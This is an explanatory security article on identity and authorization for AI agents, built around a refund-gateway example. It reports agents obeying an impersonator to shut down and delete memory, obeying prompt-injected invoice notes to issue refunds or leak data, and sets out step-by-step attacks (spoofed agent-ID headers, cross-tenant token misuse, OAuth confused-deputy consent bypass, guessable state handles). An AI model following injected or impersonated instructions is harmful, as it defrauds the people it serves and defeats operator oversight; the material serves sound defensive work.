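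Some agents can't always reach the central service, such as those at sites with unreliable connections. Salas also tested local gateways that can approve actions from stored policy. With accurate clocks, the gateways completed 60 actions without using outdated policy or repeating an action. But when he set one gateway's clock beyond its permitted error, a version that relied on time alone carried out an action about 26 milliseconds before the new policy was due to take effect. He recommends giving local gateways only the authority they need while disconnected. For the refund company, that might mean letting a remote office read its own region's invoices during an outage but holding every refund until the connection returns.

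## Failures when identity is assumed or shared

Sending every refund through the gateway helps only if the gateway correctly identifies the caller. When it doesn't, refunds usually still go through and get logged, and often the only sign of trouble is a name in the log that doesn't fit.

### A name that the caller supplies

The Agent Governance Toolkit is Microsoft's open-source software for checking agents' actions before they take effect. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, promised cryptographic identity and governance built into the execution path. flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989*, which reviews one commit, concludes that the toolkit never checks who is calling.

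The toolkit exists in five programming languages. According to the review, none of the five ties an agent's name to a verified identity before using it:

| Version | Where the agent's name comes from |
|---|---|
| Go | The `X-Agent-ID` header of the web request |
| Python | An argument from the calling code |
| Rust | A field in the request data |
| .NET | A text field, with an anonymous name as the MCP integration's last resort |
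| TypeScript | A setting fixed at startup, with authentication left to the surrounding application |

The Go version passes the name straight from the header to the policy engine, the rate limiter and the audit log, so a caller who writes "McLOVIN" in the header is identified by that name in all three.

The toolkit contains functions for verifying identity, but when the reviewer searched the Rust version for code that uses six of its security functions, only tests called them. The other versions had the same gap. Developers could not simply connect these functions, because the request handlers in the Rust, .NET and Go versions have no setting for an authenticator. Microsoft's launch post cites more than 9,500 tests, but testing a function in isolation doesn't show that the running system calls it.

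Calling the main function, `verify_peer`, would not have helped much. It is supposed to send a random challenge to another agent and check that agent's signature. The reviewer found that the Rust version ignores the other agent's ID, signs the challenge with a key the local program already holds, and then verifies that signature. The check therefore passes for any identity a program gives it. The .NET and TypeScript versions repeat this logic, although .NET first compares the two agents' names. The Go version checks only that the public key is 32 bytes long.

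### What a false name does

Suppose the refund gateway trusted such a header and allowed each name 10 calls a minute. An attacker with a program on the company's network could choose among three tactics:

| Name the attacker sends | Policy | Rate limit | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accounts-assistant` | Allows refunds of up to 200 dollars | Uses up the assistant's 10 calls, so clerks' refunds fail | Attributes the attacker's refunds to the assistant |
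| A new invented name for each call | Applies the rule for unknown callers | Starts a new count each time, so the limit never takes effect | Lists agents that do not exist |
| No name, with a default identity in place | Applies the rule for the default identity | Counts all unnamed callers together | Records one name for all of them |

The false log entry can cause harm long after the refund. An operator who trusts the entry will revoke the accounts assistant's credential, which stops the clerks' work but not the attacker, who never used that credential.

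The log may also be unreliable. The reviewer reports that the Rust version keeps its log in memory, so a restart erases it. If the operator sets a maximum size, a full log discards its oldest entries. The integrity check then reports tampering because the first remaining entry refers to a deleted one, so an investigator could not tell an altered log from a full one.

### What Microsoft confirms

Microsoft has confirmed one of the reviewer's findings, that the .NET integration gives unidentified callers a default identity. The reviewer found that the integration looks for the caller's identity in three fields of the authenticated session, then in a store that the caller can control. If it finds nothing, it uses the fixed name `did:mcp:anonymous` without warning. Microsoft's *Announcing Agent Governance Toolkit MCP Extensions for .NET* (2026) says that the package falls back to a configurable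 default such as this one so that operators can write policies that distinguish trusted callers from anonymous ones.

That design is reasonable if the policy lets anonymous callers do almost nothing. But the sample code in the announcement sets the default identity to `did:mcp:server`, which looks like the name of a trusted component, and the sample policy allows a tool by its name without checking the caller. The announcement describes the package as failing closed by default, which means refusing when something is wrong, but the defaults it lists cover unsafe tool descriptions, tool output, auditing and metrics, and none of them requires an authenticated caller.

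The other findings come from one reviewer, but the review gives file names and line numbers for many of them, so anyone with that version of the code can check those. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists challenge-response handshakes among its defences against impersonation but does not address the claim that the handshake verifies its own key. It warns that a developer who imports the governance module without configuring any policies gets a false "governed" status, and it recommends using `agt doctor` and `agt audit` to see what the toolkit is enforcing.

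Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, and it is unclear whether a later version fixes the identity checks. The toolkit's *Changelog* contains only a notice that documentation is coming. The review also made a smaller finding that two Rust packages contained identical copies of the MCP code, so fixing one would leave the other broken. Microsoft may have addressed this, since its documentation for *agentmesh 4.0.0* now names one package as the main version and describes the MCP part of the other as a deprecated link to it.

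A deployment of the toolkit can still be safe if something in front of it authenticates callers. For instance, a proxy could authenticate each adapter and overwrite the `X-Agent-ID` header, as long as agents can't reach the toolkit any other way. In .NET, the operator can configure the web framework's authentication to fill one of the three fields, and set an alert for `did:mcp:anonymous` in the log.

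The general fix is to take identity only from a verified proof. IETF's *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), a draft and not a standard, uses the term "accepted result" for the output of a successful verification, including its scope and limitations. Programmers can enforce the rule in code by making the policy function accept only an object that the verifier creates. A developer who mistakenly passes the function a header then gets an error before the software runs.

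### A genuine token from the wrong company

A gateway can verify a token and still omit the one check that matters. Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft service that responds to incidents in customers' cloud systems. In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in it under the catalogue number CVE-2026-32173. The public record, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), says only that improper authentication let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network. The security company Enclave published a fuller account, which flyingpenguin summarises. The attack worked like this:

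1. The attacker signs in to Entra, Microsoft's identity service, with an account at any organisation.
2. Entra issues a token for the SRE Agent's message hub, because Microsoft had registered the hub as open to accounts from every organisation.
3. The hub checks that the token is genuine and that the hub is its intended audience. Both checks pass.
4. The hub doesn't check whether the caller belongs to the organisation whose agent it is connecting to.
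5. The hub sends every event to every connected client, so the attacker can read the victim's events.

The audience check could not have stopped this, because every customer's token was meant for the same service. A service with many customers also has to compare the caller's organisation, or tenant, with the tenant that owns the data. The refund company would make the equivalent mistake if it let anyone with an account at its sign-on provider read its invoices.

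Microsoft rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10, while STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists it at 7.5. The two ratings differ only on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component. In both, the loss of confidentiality is high and there is no effect on integrity or availability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 3 April, but judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

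An operator would have seen very little, since each connection came from a valid account with a valid token. Operators can spot a caller whose tenant differs from the data's tenant only if the log records both. The hub should refuse callers from the wrong tenant when they connect, and check each event against each recipient before sending it. The event check also protects one customer's teams from one another. A company that runs a gateway for its own staff can take the simpler option of registering it for a single tenant.

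Microsoft runs the service, so customers had to rely on Microsoft's fix. The same product later had a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-62830, which Callahan describes in the trade outlet Forkast. Microsoft rated it 9.9. Missing authorization could let an attacker reach resources across the infrastructure that the agent manages.

Coder, a platform for cloud development environments, made a similar omission when identifying virtual machines on Azure. It checked that the certificate sent with a machine's identity message came from a trusted Azure authority. Corgea's *PKCS#7 signature bypass in Azure instance identity allows unauthenticated agent token theft* reports that it did not check the signature on the message. Certificates are public, so an attacker could attach a genuine one to a forged message that named someone else's machine. Coder would then return the session token of that machine's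 workspace agent, which is an ordinary helper program, not an AI agent. The attacker also needed the machine's ID, a long random value that is hard to learn without earlier access.

### A familiar name in a new channel

Sometimes no software checks identity, and the model has to infer it from the conversation. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break live agents. The agents talked to people through the chat service Discord and could run any command on their own virtual machines. The researchers tested whether one of them could pass as Chris, the owner of an agent named Ash.

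The researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the Discord user ID behind the name had not changed.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. It complied with instructions to shut down and to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past interactions. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

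The user ID was the same in both channels. Ash seems to have refused the first time only because it had already seen that ID under another name. If Ash had compared the ID with Chris's own, it could have refused in both channels. This single demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. They note that this is specific to Discord and harder to reproduce on platforms without stable IDs. It also relies on the model to compare the IDs, and a persuasive message might lead it to skip the check. Ash could also edit its own instruction files, and the researcher had it do so.

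A stronger fix is to check the sender's ID in software, so that the model doesn't decide who the owner is. The runtime can read the user ID from Discord's message data, and the gateway can refuse a shutdown or deletion unless that ID belongs to the owner. If the log records both the display name and the ID, an operator can look for one name used by two IDs, or an ID whose display name changed shortly before a privileged request.

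Network location, like a display name, does not prove identity. Microsoft (2026) describes AutoJack, a chain of three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio, its research prototype for building agents. The first was that the software trusted connections from localhost, the computer it was running on. A local agent runs on that computer too, so a hostile web page could use the agent to make trusted connections. The chain does not work on current versions. The fix is to require a credential from local programs as well as remote ones.

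### One client ID for every client

In these cases the gateway was wrong about one caller. A gateway can also fail when an outside service treats many callers as one. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes such an attack on MCP proxies, which are servers that connect many MCP clients to an outside service. It calls this a confused deputy problem.

Suppose the payment provider runs its own authorization server, and the refund gateway is registered there under one fixed client ID, `refund-gateway`. Suppose also that the company lets MCP clients register themselves at the gateway, instead of registering them in advance. The attack then works as follows:

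1. The clerk connects the accounts assistant. The provider asks whether `refund-gateway` may have access, and the clerk approves. The provider stores a cookie in the clerk's browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a new client at the gateway, with a redirect address at attacker.example.
3. The attacker sends the clerk a link that starts a sign-in for the new client.
4. The clerk clicks the link, and the browser arrives at the payment provider with the usual client ID, `refund-gateway`.
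5. The provider finds its cookie, skips the consent page and returns a code to the gateway.
6. The gateway exchanges this code for a payment token. It then creates a code of its own for the new client and sends the browser to attacker.example with it.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for a gateway token and can now make requests as the clerk.

The attacker never receives the payment token but doesn't need it, because the gateway will use it on the attacker's behalf. Several other protections don't stop this. The PKCE check passes because the attacker began the sign-in and knows the secret. The redirect address matches the registration because the attacker wrote the registration. The audience check passes because the new token has the right audience.

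The damage depends on what the gateway allows an unknown client. If it applies only the clerk's own limit, the attacker can issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. If it also applies a registered maximum for each client, and new clients start at zero, the attacker can't issue any.

The provider's log shows an ordinary sign-in by `refund-gateway`. The signs of the attack are at the gateway, where an unknown client has recently registered and a later sign-in sends a code to an unfamiliar domain. The clerk may notice only that the browser passed through the provider's site without a prompt.

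### Consent for each client

To fix this, the Model Context Protocol requires per-client consent. The gateway keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved and checks it before sending the browser to the provider. If the client is not on the list, the gateway first shows its own consent page with the client's name, the scopes it requests at the provider and the redirect address.

In the example, the clerk would see an unexpected request from a client that sends its codes to attacker.example. The address is more useful here than the name, because the client chose its own name.

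The consent page needs some protection of its own:

- **Framing.** The gateway must stop other websites from displaying the page inside their own. Otherwise an attacker could place it invisibly under a harmless button and collect the clerk's click.
- **Forged approvals.** The gateway must reject an approval that another website submits through the clerk's browser.
- **Cookies.** If the gateway remembers approvals in a cookie, the cookie must be tied to the client ID. A cookie that records only that the user has consented would recreate the provider's mistake at the gateway.
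- **Redirect address.** The address in the request must match the registered one exactly, with no wildcards.

OAuth uses a random value called `state` to link the start of a sign-in to its end. The gateway stores the value, sends it with the browser, and checks that the same value comes back. The gateway must also wait until the clerk approves before storing the value. If it stored the value when the consent page opened, the browser would already have what it needed to pass the final check, and an attacker could craft a request that bypassed the page. Each value should work once and expire soon, for example after 10 minutes.

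The attack works only when all of its conditions hold, so an operator can also prevent it by removing one. The company cannot change how the payment provider uses cookies, but it can register its adapters in advance and turn off self-registration. It would still need per-client consent if it later opened the gateway to unknown clients.

### Shared service accounts

A service account is an identity for software instead of a person. Many companies give several programs the same one, because each new account takes time to create and approve. Suppose the accounts, coding and support assistants all connect to the gateway as `svc-agents`, and an auditor finds these entries:

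```
10:00:01 account=svc-agents action=issue_refund invoice=4471 amount=140.00
10:00:04 account=svc-agents action=issue_refund invoice=5120 amount=180.00
```

The clerk asked for the first refund, but nobody can explain the second. Any of the 150 instances could have sent it.

Other evidence may not identify which assistant made a request. Network addresses help only if each assistant has its own, and containers on a shared cluster or programs behind a load balancer often don't. The company could have each adapter add its name to the request, which would help with debugging but prove no more than the `X-Agent-ID` header does.

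A shared account also hides warning signs. A refund request from the coding assistant should raise an alarm, since that assistant has no reason to issue refunds. The same request looks normal when it comes from `svc-agents`, and the gateway allows it. Entrust's *Agentic AI Threat Model* (2026) makes the same case for distinct agent identities, though Entrust sells identity products.

An operator can often recognise a shared account without reading any logs, because nobody can list all the programs that would stop if it were disabled. This is also what makes it hard to retire. A gradual change is safer than a sudden one:

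1. Register a separate identity for each assistant, with only the permissions that assistant needs.
2. Move one assistant at a time and keep logging every use of the old account.
3. When all three have moved, trace whatever still uses the old account. It may be a forgotten script or someone who copied the credential.
4. Remove the old account's permissions, starting with refunds.
5. Disable the account for a few weeks, then delete it.

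Sharing can also happen by accident. A toolkit that gives every unauthenticated caller the name `did:mcp:anonymous` creates a shared account, and its logs are as hard to read as those of a deliberately shared one.

### State handles treated as proof of identity

Siddique (2026) explains in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the July 2026 version of MCP is stateless. The protocol no longer has a session header, and any server instance can handle any request. A server that has to remember something between requests therefore gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart number, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument.

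The gateway might identify each refund draft by a handle. It stores the clerk's draft for invoice 4471 as `draft-10428`, and the assistant uses that handle to add details before anyone approves the refund. If another user's agent then sends `draft-10428` with a new destination account, the gateway confirms that the caller's token is genuine and changes the destination without checking whose draft it is.

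The Model Context Protocol calls this state handle hijacking and forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. A handle is a poor secret because it is a tool argument, so it passes through the model's context and can end up in chat transcripts, logs and messages to sub-agents.

Numbered drafts are also easy to guess. An attacker who has `draft-10430` can try the numbers just below it. Even if the gateway picked five-digit numbers at random, with 500 drafts open among 100,000 possible numbers, the attacker would find one about every 200 attempts, or every 20 minutes at 10 calls a minute. Long random handles that expire make guessing impractical, but they don't stop someone who has read the handle in a log.

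The main fix is to store each item under both the verified user and the handle. The clerk's draft becomes `clerk-27:draft-10428`, and the gateway takes the first part from the caller's token, never from the request. If clerk 31 sends `draft-10428`, the gateway looks for `clerk-31:draft-10428` and finds nothing. Repeated failed lookups from one caller suggest guessing. Without this protection, the sign is a draft that one user created and another changed, provided the log records both names.

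Sub-agents can still do their work under this scheme. The invoice checker's token names clerk 27 as its subject, so the checker can open the clerk's draft. The token's scope determines whether the checker can change anything.

The repair fails if the assistants all connect as `svc-agents` and the gateway receives no user, because every draft then begins with `svc-agents:` and any instance can open any of them. The company has to separate the accounts before the repair can work.

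Some sharing is legitimate, for instance when a manager has to approve the clerk's draft. The gateway should then record that this manager may open the draft, instead of accepting anyone who knows its number.

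## Limits of authentication when an agent is deceived

Successful authentication confirms that a refund request came from the accounts assistant's adapter and that the assistant is working for the clerk. It does not show why the model asked for the refund. Otsuka and colleagues explain that workload identity shows that a trusted process is calling but does not guarantee what that process will do next. If the model has read a malicious invoice, the genuine adapter can send the attacker's request with the clerk's authority.

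### The compiler and the billing file

The name for this problem comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

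The billing records were also in SYSX. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had its licence.

The operating system had correctly identified the compiler, so better authentication would not have helped. Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and finds problems with each. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Some users could legitimately write to SYSX, and banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

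According to Hardy, the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. It needed the user's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use. The write to the billing file would have failed under the user's authority. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

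### The same mistake with an invoice

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a case in which a user lacks a permission, a deputy has it, and the deputy uses it in response to the user's request. In the refund example, the customer is the user, because the customer can't issue refunds and the clerk can. The assistant, which can also issue refunds, is the deceived deputy, and the note attached to the invoice acts as the customer's request.

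The gateway has no credential for the customer and identifies only the clerk and the assistant. This weakens Tallam's claim that limiting an agent to the authority shared by everyone in its delegation chain rules out the confused deputy by design. The limit does stop a clerk from using the assistant to exceed the clerk's own rights. But the customer never delegated anything and is not in the chain, so the assistant can still use the clerk's right to issue refunds when it follows the note.

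Suppose the clerk writes, "Check invoice 4471 and refund the customer if we charged them twice." The task grant allows one refund on that invoice but does not fix the destination. The table shows what happens if the model obeys different instructions in the note.

| Instruction in the note | Limit that stops it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 900 dollars | The adapter's 200-dollar maximum | Refused |
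| Deploy a software update | The adapter's scopes | Refused |
| Refund invoice 5120 too | The task grant | Refused |
| Send the 140 dollars to a bank account added today | Company policy on new accounts | Refused |
| Send the 140 dollars to a bank account added eight days ago | None | Allowed |
| Refund 140 dollars to the original card, although there was no duplicate charge | None | Allowed |

Scope reduces what the attacker can gain, but the last two requests are within every limit, so the gateway can't distinguish them from refunds the clerk wanted.

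A programmer could work out which of the compiler's authorities each write should use, but a language model has no comparable place to mark the difference. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands inside the database engine. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it.

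David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

### Capabilities and who chooses the resource

Hardy proposed combining the name of a resource with the right to use it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one, so the compiler would never use its own authority on that file by mistake.

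This works well for the refund if the clerk chooses the invoice. The clerk clicks invoice 4471 in the accounts application, which gives the assistant a capability to refund that invoice to the original card. The assistant has no capability to refund invoice 5120 or send the refund to another bank account, even if the note names them.

Capabilities work less well when the model has to choose which invoice to refund. Suppose the clerk writes, "Find the duplicate charge this customer complained about and refund it." The clerk doesn't know which invoice it is, so the application gives the assistant capabilities for all 30 of the customer's invoices. The model reads the invoices and picks one. The note can influence that choice, and the capability is valid whichever invoice the model picks.

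Capabilities are also difficult to use in practice, because a model handles text and cannot hold an unforgeable reference. The runtime has to keep the capabilities and give the model labels for them, such as "invoice A". A label names a resource but does not carry the right to act on it, so the name and the right that a capability combines are separate again.

This limit does not depend on language models. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in 2016 that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. They stop an attacker from supplying a reference to a resource the attacker may not use. They don't always stop an attacker from influencing how a program uses a capability it already has. The three kinds of influence that they identified all have equivalents in the refund:

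| Kind of influence | In their formal model | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The attacker controls a value that the deputy writes | The note changes the amount, within the capability's limit |
| Control flow | The attacker controls a condition that decides which write takes place | The note falsely claims a duplicate charge, so the model issues a refund |
| Initial state | The deputy already holds a capability and uses it later under the attacker's influence | The assistant still has a refund capability from an earlier task |

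Given this proof, Surapani and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that the confused deputy cannot arise if a system strictly follows the capability discipline. They also found no agent framework that applies the discipline from end to end. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) claims more narrowly that capabilities address the classical attack on a single call, but that a program that runs many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once.

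Capabilities are still worth using wherever a person or trusted software can choose the resource before the model reads any hostile text.

### How aiAuthZ identifies the user behind a call

aiAuthZ, the gateway by Kodathala, addresses a different part of the problem. It prevents text in the model's context from changing whose authority applies to a call.

The gateway runs on a separate host from the agent. Its policy, the users' keys and the stored secrets are all on that host, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. A deceived agent therefore can't rewrite its own rules. Each user has a secret key and one of four roles, which are owner, member, guest and system. The clerk's refund would go through these steps:

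1. The clerk's program computes an HMAC code over five fields: the user's ID, the session's ID, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time.
2. The gateway checks that the message is no more than 300 seconds old, that the code is correct and that the nonce is new.
3. The first verified message ties the session to the clerk. The gateway rejects messages from any other user in that session.
4. The gateway records the clerk's latest verified message as the session's active message, for a limited time.
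5. The model produces a refund call. The runtime sends it to the gateway with its own service token, the session's ID and the active message's ID.
6. The gateway uses the active message to identify the clerk and checks whether the clerk's role may use the refund tool. By default, it refuses any tool that the policy does not list.
7. It checks the call's arguments. The policy can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of a write.
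8. It applies the tool's rate limit, records the decision in a log and returns its verdict with a reason.

Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. Someone who rewrote the entire log could rebuild the chain, so the operator also needs to store the latest hash elsewhere.

The argument rules Kodathala describes do not include a limit on money, so the company would have to add its 200-dollar limit. The session rule would also require two clerks who share an assistant in a team chat to have separate sessions.

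The link in step 5 proves that the clerk sent a message recently, but not that the refund follows from it. The gateway does not compare the call with the text of the message. If the clerk writes "Summarise invoice 4471" and the note causes the model to issue a refund, the runtime attaches the ID of the clerk's genuine message. The role check passes because the clerk is allowed to issue refunds.

The same is true of the signed QR-code receipt that the gateway produces for each accepted message. The receipt verified in 94% of tests across eight conditions, including compression and screenshots, and the system accepted no forgeries in 25 trials with the wrong key. The receipt is good evidence of what the clerk wrote, but it can't show that the assistant did what the clerk asked.

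aiAuthZ is much more useful if the attacker is someone other than the verified user. It would have defeated the researcher in *Agents of Chaos* who posed as an agent's owner by changing a display name, because that researcher did not have the owner's key.

### Fifteen models and eight attacks

To measure the refusal rates of 38% to 100% without the gateway, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. He ran each scenario five times per model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. He counted a scenario as an attempted attack if the model made the dangerous call even once.

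Fable 5 was the only model to refuse all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only three. The range excludes Qwen3 Max, which refused one of four, because its provider's rate limit prevented the other tests. These rates understate how often a model would refuse in a single run, since one failure in five runs was enough to count against it.

With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool. The decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, so the check would not noticeably slow the model. Putting the runtime on another machine would add network delay.

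The zero is weak evidence of the gateway's strength, because Kodathala set the caller's role to non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Any working policy engine with that rule would have refused the calls. Kodathala acknowledges this and emphasises that the outcome was the same for every model. This is an advantage because the company could change models without changing what the gateway blocks. But the experiment did not test a deceived model working for an owner, which is closer to the clerk's situation.

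In another test, Kodathala placed an instruction to leak data in the middle of a log and increased the log's length from about 500 to 48,000 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused with the shortest log but attempted the leak with each longer one. Five models made 12 attempts in total, and the gateway blocked them all. The log's length did not affect the gateway because it does not read the surrounding text.

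### The banking test

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks along with hostile instructions hidden in the data they read. Its banking tasks resemble the refund example because the attack takes place under the user's own identity. Kodathala tested two models on 20 combinations of task and attack in each condition. He also tested spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it.

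| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made for the attacker's benefit, including payments and two password changes. No attack had succeeded without a defence either, so the test could not show a reduction in successful attacks. The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which lowered both models' completion rate from 100% to 80%.

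The gateway relied on a list of known payees. Identity did not contribute to these results because the user and the injected instruction had the same identity. Kodathala notes that any policy layer with the same list would have blocked the same calls. For the refund company, signed messages from clerks would therefore not replace a rule on where refunds may go.

### Nine incidents and two simpler designs

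The value of identity is clearer in Kodathala's comparison on nine *Agents of Chaos* cases. The full gateway blocked all nine, rules on arguments alone blocked four, and delegation tokens alone blocked none. In the five cases the argument rules missed, someone impersonated another user and requested a tool that the real user was allowed to use. Because those rules did not check who was making the request, they could only allow the tool for everyone or refuse it for everyone.

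Kodathala attributes the score of zero to a mismatch of purpose, since delegation tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine. Because he modelled both simpler designs himself, the scores measure what each part of his gateway adds, not how competing systems compare.

He also ran the attacks against six models to see how often they attempted the dangerous call. In the seven authorization cases, the models made six attempts across 42 combinations of case and model, and the gateway blocked all six. Six attempts is a small sample for judging how the gateway performs against live models.

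Kodathala designed the system he tested and wrote its policies. His paper is unusually open about results that don't favour the system, and he has released the code and transcripts so others can check the work. He did not compare the gateway with defences that run inside the agent's own software, so it is unclear how much security the separate host adds.

Kodathala states that only the argument and rate rules apply to an injection that acts under the user's own authority. An attacker who knows those rules can stay within them. The rules also have no effect if a runtime uses its own overlapping tools instead of the gateway, so Kodathala provides a program that checks a runtime's configuration for such tools.

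David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an injection, so an operator who investigates failed calls may notice an attack before it succeeds. aiAuthZ helps by logging the reason for each refusal, but it also returns that reason to the caller, which could help the attacker improve the injection. A gateway could return a general refusal to the agent and keep the details in its log.

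### Tracking what influenced a call

To distinguish a refund the clerk wanted from one the note caused, the system needs to know where the information behind the call came from. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves. A rule can then forbid data from an untrusted source from determining a sensitive argument, such as a refund's destination.

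Surapani and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. Fides tracks labels through an agent's work and enforces policy on them. CaMeL turns the user's trusted request into a program and runs it with a special interpreter, so text the agent reads later can't change the sequence of steps.

To handle the clerk's request, that program might read invoice 4471, look for a second charge and, if it finds one, refund the original card. The note can't add another refund or change the destination because the program never takes refund instructions or destinations from the invoice.

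The note might still affect the condition. If the system reads the invoice to decide whether there was a second charge, a false statement there can trigger the refund. This is the control-flow attack that Rajani and colleagues analyze. A tracker that follows only copied values would miss it, because the amount and destination are correct. Full provenance tracking also labels every action that depends on an untrusted condition. Rajani and colleagues proved that this prevents all confused deputy attacks in their small programming language.

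Strict full tracking would also block legitimate refunds, since the decision to issue one usually depends on something in the invoice. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) shows this problem in a more general model, where an action with several causes may normally use only the authority that all of those causes carry. The customer's note carries no authority to issue refunds, so a refund it influenced would have none either. Any exception has to be a separate, authorized step.

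Gallo gives a mathematical proof but does not test a working system. The proof also assumes a complete record of what caused each action. With a language model, anything in the context may have affected the output, so to be safe the record would have to include every document in the context.

The practical solution is to check the untrusted claim against a trusted source. Before allowing the refund, the gateway can check the payment service's records and refuse if the customer paid only once, whatever is written in the note. This check would stop the last request in the table of injected instructions, which no scope could stop. It works for duplicate charges because the payment service has a record of them, but not for a claim that goods arrived damaged.

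### Reducing authority after reading

A simpler approach is to assume that anything the model reads has influenced it. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's information has only that party's privileges. After reading the customer's invoice, the accounts assistant could do only what the customer could, so it could not issue a refund.

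Surapani and colleagues propose a less strict version in which an agent that has read untrusted content needs new authorization before it changes anything. Every refund starts with an invoice, which is untrusted content, so a clerk who handles 40 refunds a day would have to approve all 40.

The company could reduce this burden by separating reading from acting. One model, with no access to the refund tool, would read the invoice and return only an amount, a date and an invoice number. A second model with the refund tool would see those fields but not the note. The attacker might still get a wrong number into a field, but could not pass an instruction to the second model. However, the assistant could not act on useful information that didn't fit the fields.

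### What a confirmation should show

A person can catch some errors that the gateway's rules miss, provided the confirmation page shows the relevant facts. Surapani and colleagues recommend listing the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it. They also recommend letting the user narrow or edit the action as well as approve or refuse it. For a suspicious refund, the page might read:

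```
Refund:              140.00 USD on invoice 4471
Destination:         bank account ending 8802, added 8 days ago
Original payment:    card ending 1174
Second charge:       none found
Sources used:        clerk's message, customer's note
```

The gateway should fill in these lines from its own records and the payment service's. If the model wrote the summary, it could repeat the attacker's false claims, and the clerk would then approve the refund based on the same false evidence.

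Confirmation can also soften a rule that is too strict. In the AgentDojo test, a gateway that asked the user about a new payee instead of refusing could have allowed the legitimate payment. Stopping the injected payments would then have depended on the user noticing an unfamiliar recipient.

### Harm from permitted calls

Some attacks use only calls that are harmless by themselves. Suppose the company also lets the accounts assistant email customers. In the note on invoice 4471, the customer instructs the model to read a competitor's invoices and email back their contents. The clerk is allowed to read both companies' invoices, and the customer is on the approved recipient list, so both calls are permitted and the customer learns the competitor's prices.

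A gateway that evaluates each call separately can't stop this without blocking normal work, because clerks need to read invoices and email customers. If it checks only the email's recipient and the sender's permissions, the result is the same whether or not the assistant has just read the competitor's invoices. Checking the email's text might catch a copied invoice, but the model could paraphrase or encode the information.

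The gateway therefore has to remember earlier calls. It could record which customers' data the assistant has read during a task and allow emails only to a customer who is entitled to all of it:

| Invoices read during the task | Email to customer A | Email to customer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Customer A's | Allowed | Refused |
| Customer A's and customer B's | Refused | Refused |

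The drawback, shown in the last row, is that a clerk who asks the assistant to handle two customers' complaints in one task can't have it email either customer. The company could start a new task with an empty context for each customer, or let the assistant send a fixed template that contains no invoice data.

The record also has to follow the data between agents. If the invoice checker reads the competitor's prices and passes them to another agent that sends the email, a gateway that keeps separate histories for the two agents will not link the email to the earlier read. Stored memory creates the same problem over a longer period. The assistant might save the note's instruction today and follow it next week, after a clerk has sent a new, genuine message. Surapani and colleagues recommend that untrusted content keep its label when an agent stores it, so that a later session does not treat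 it as trusted.

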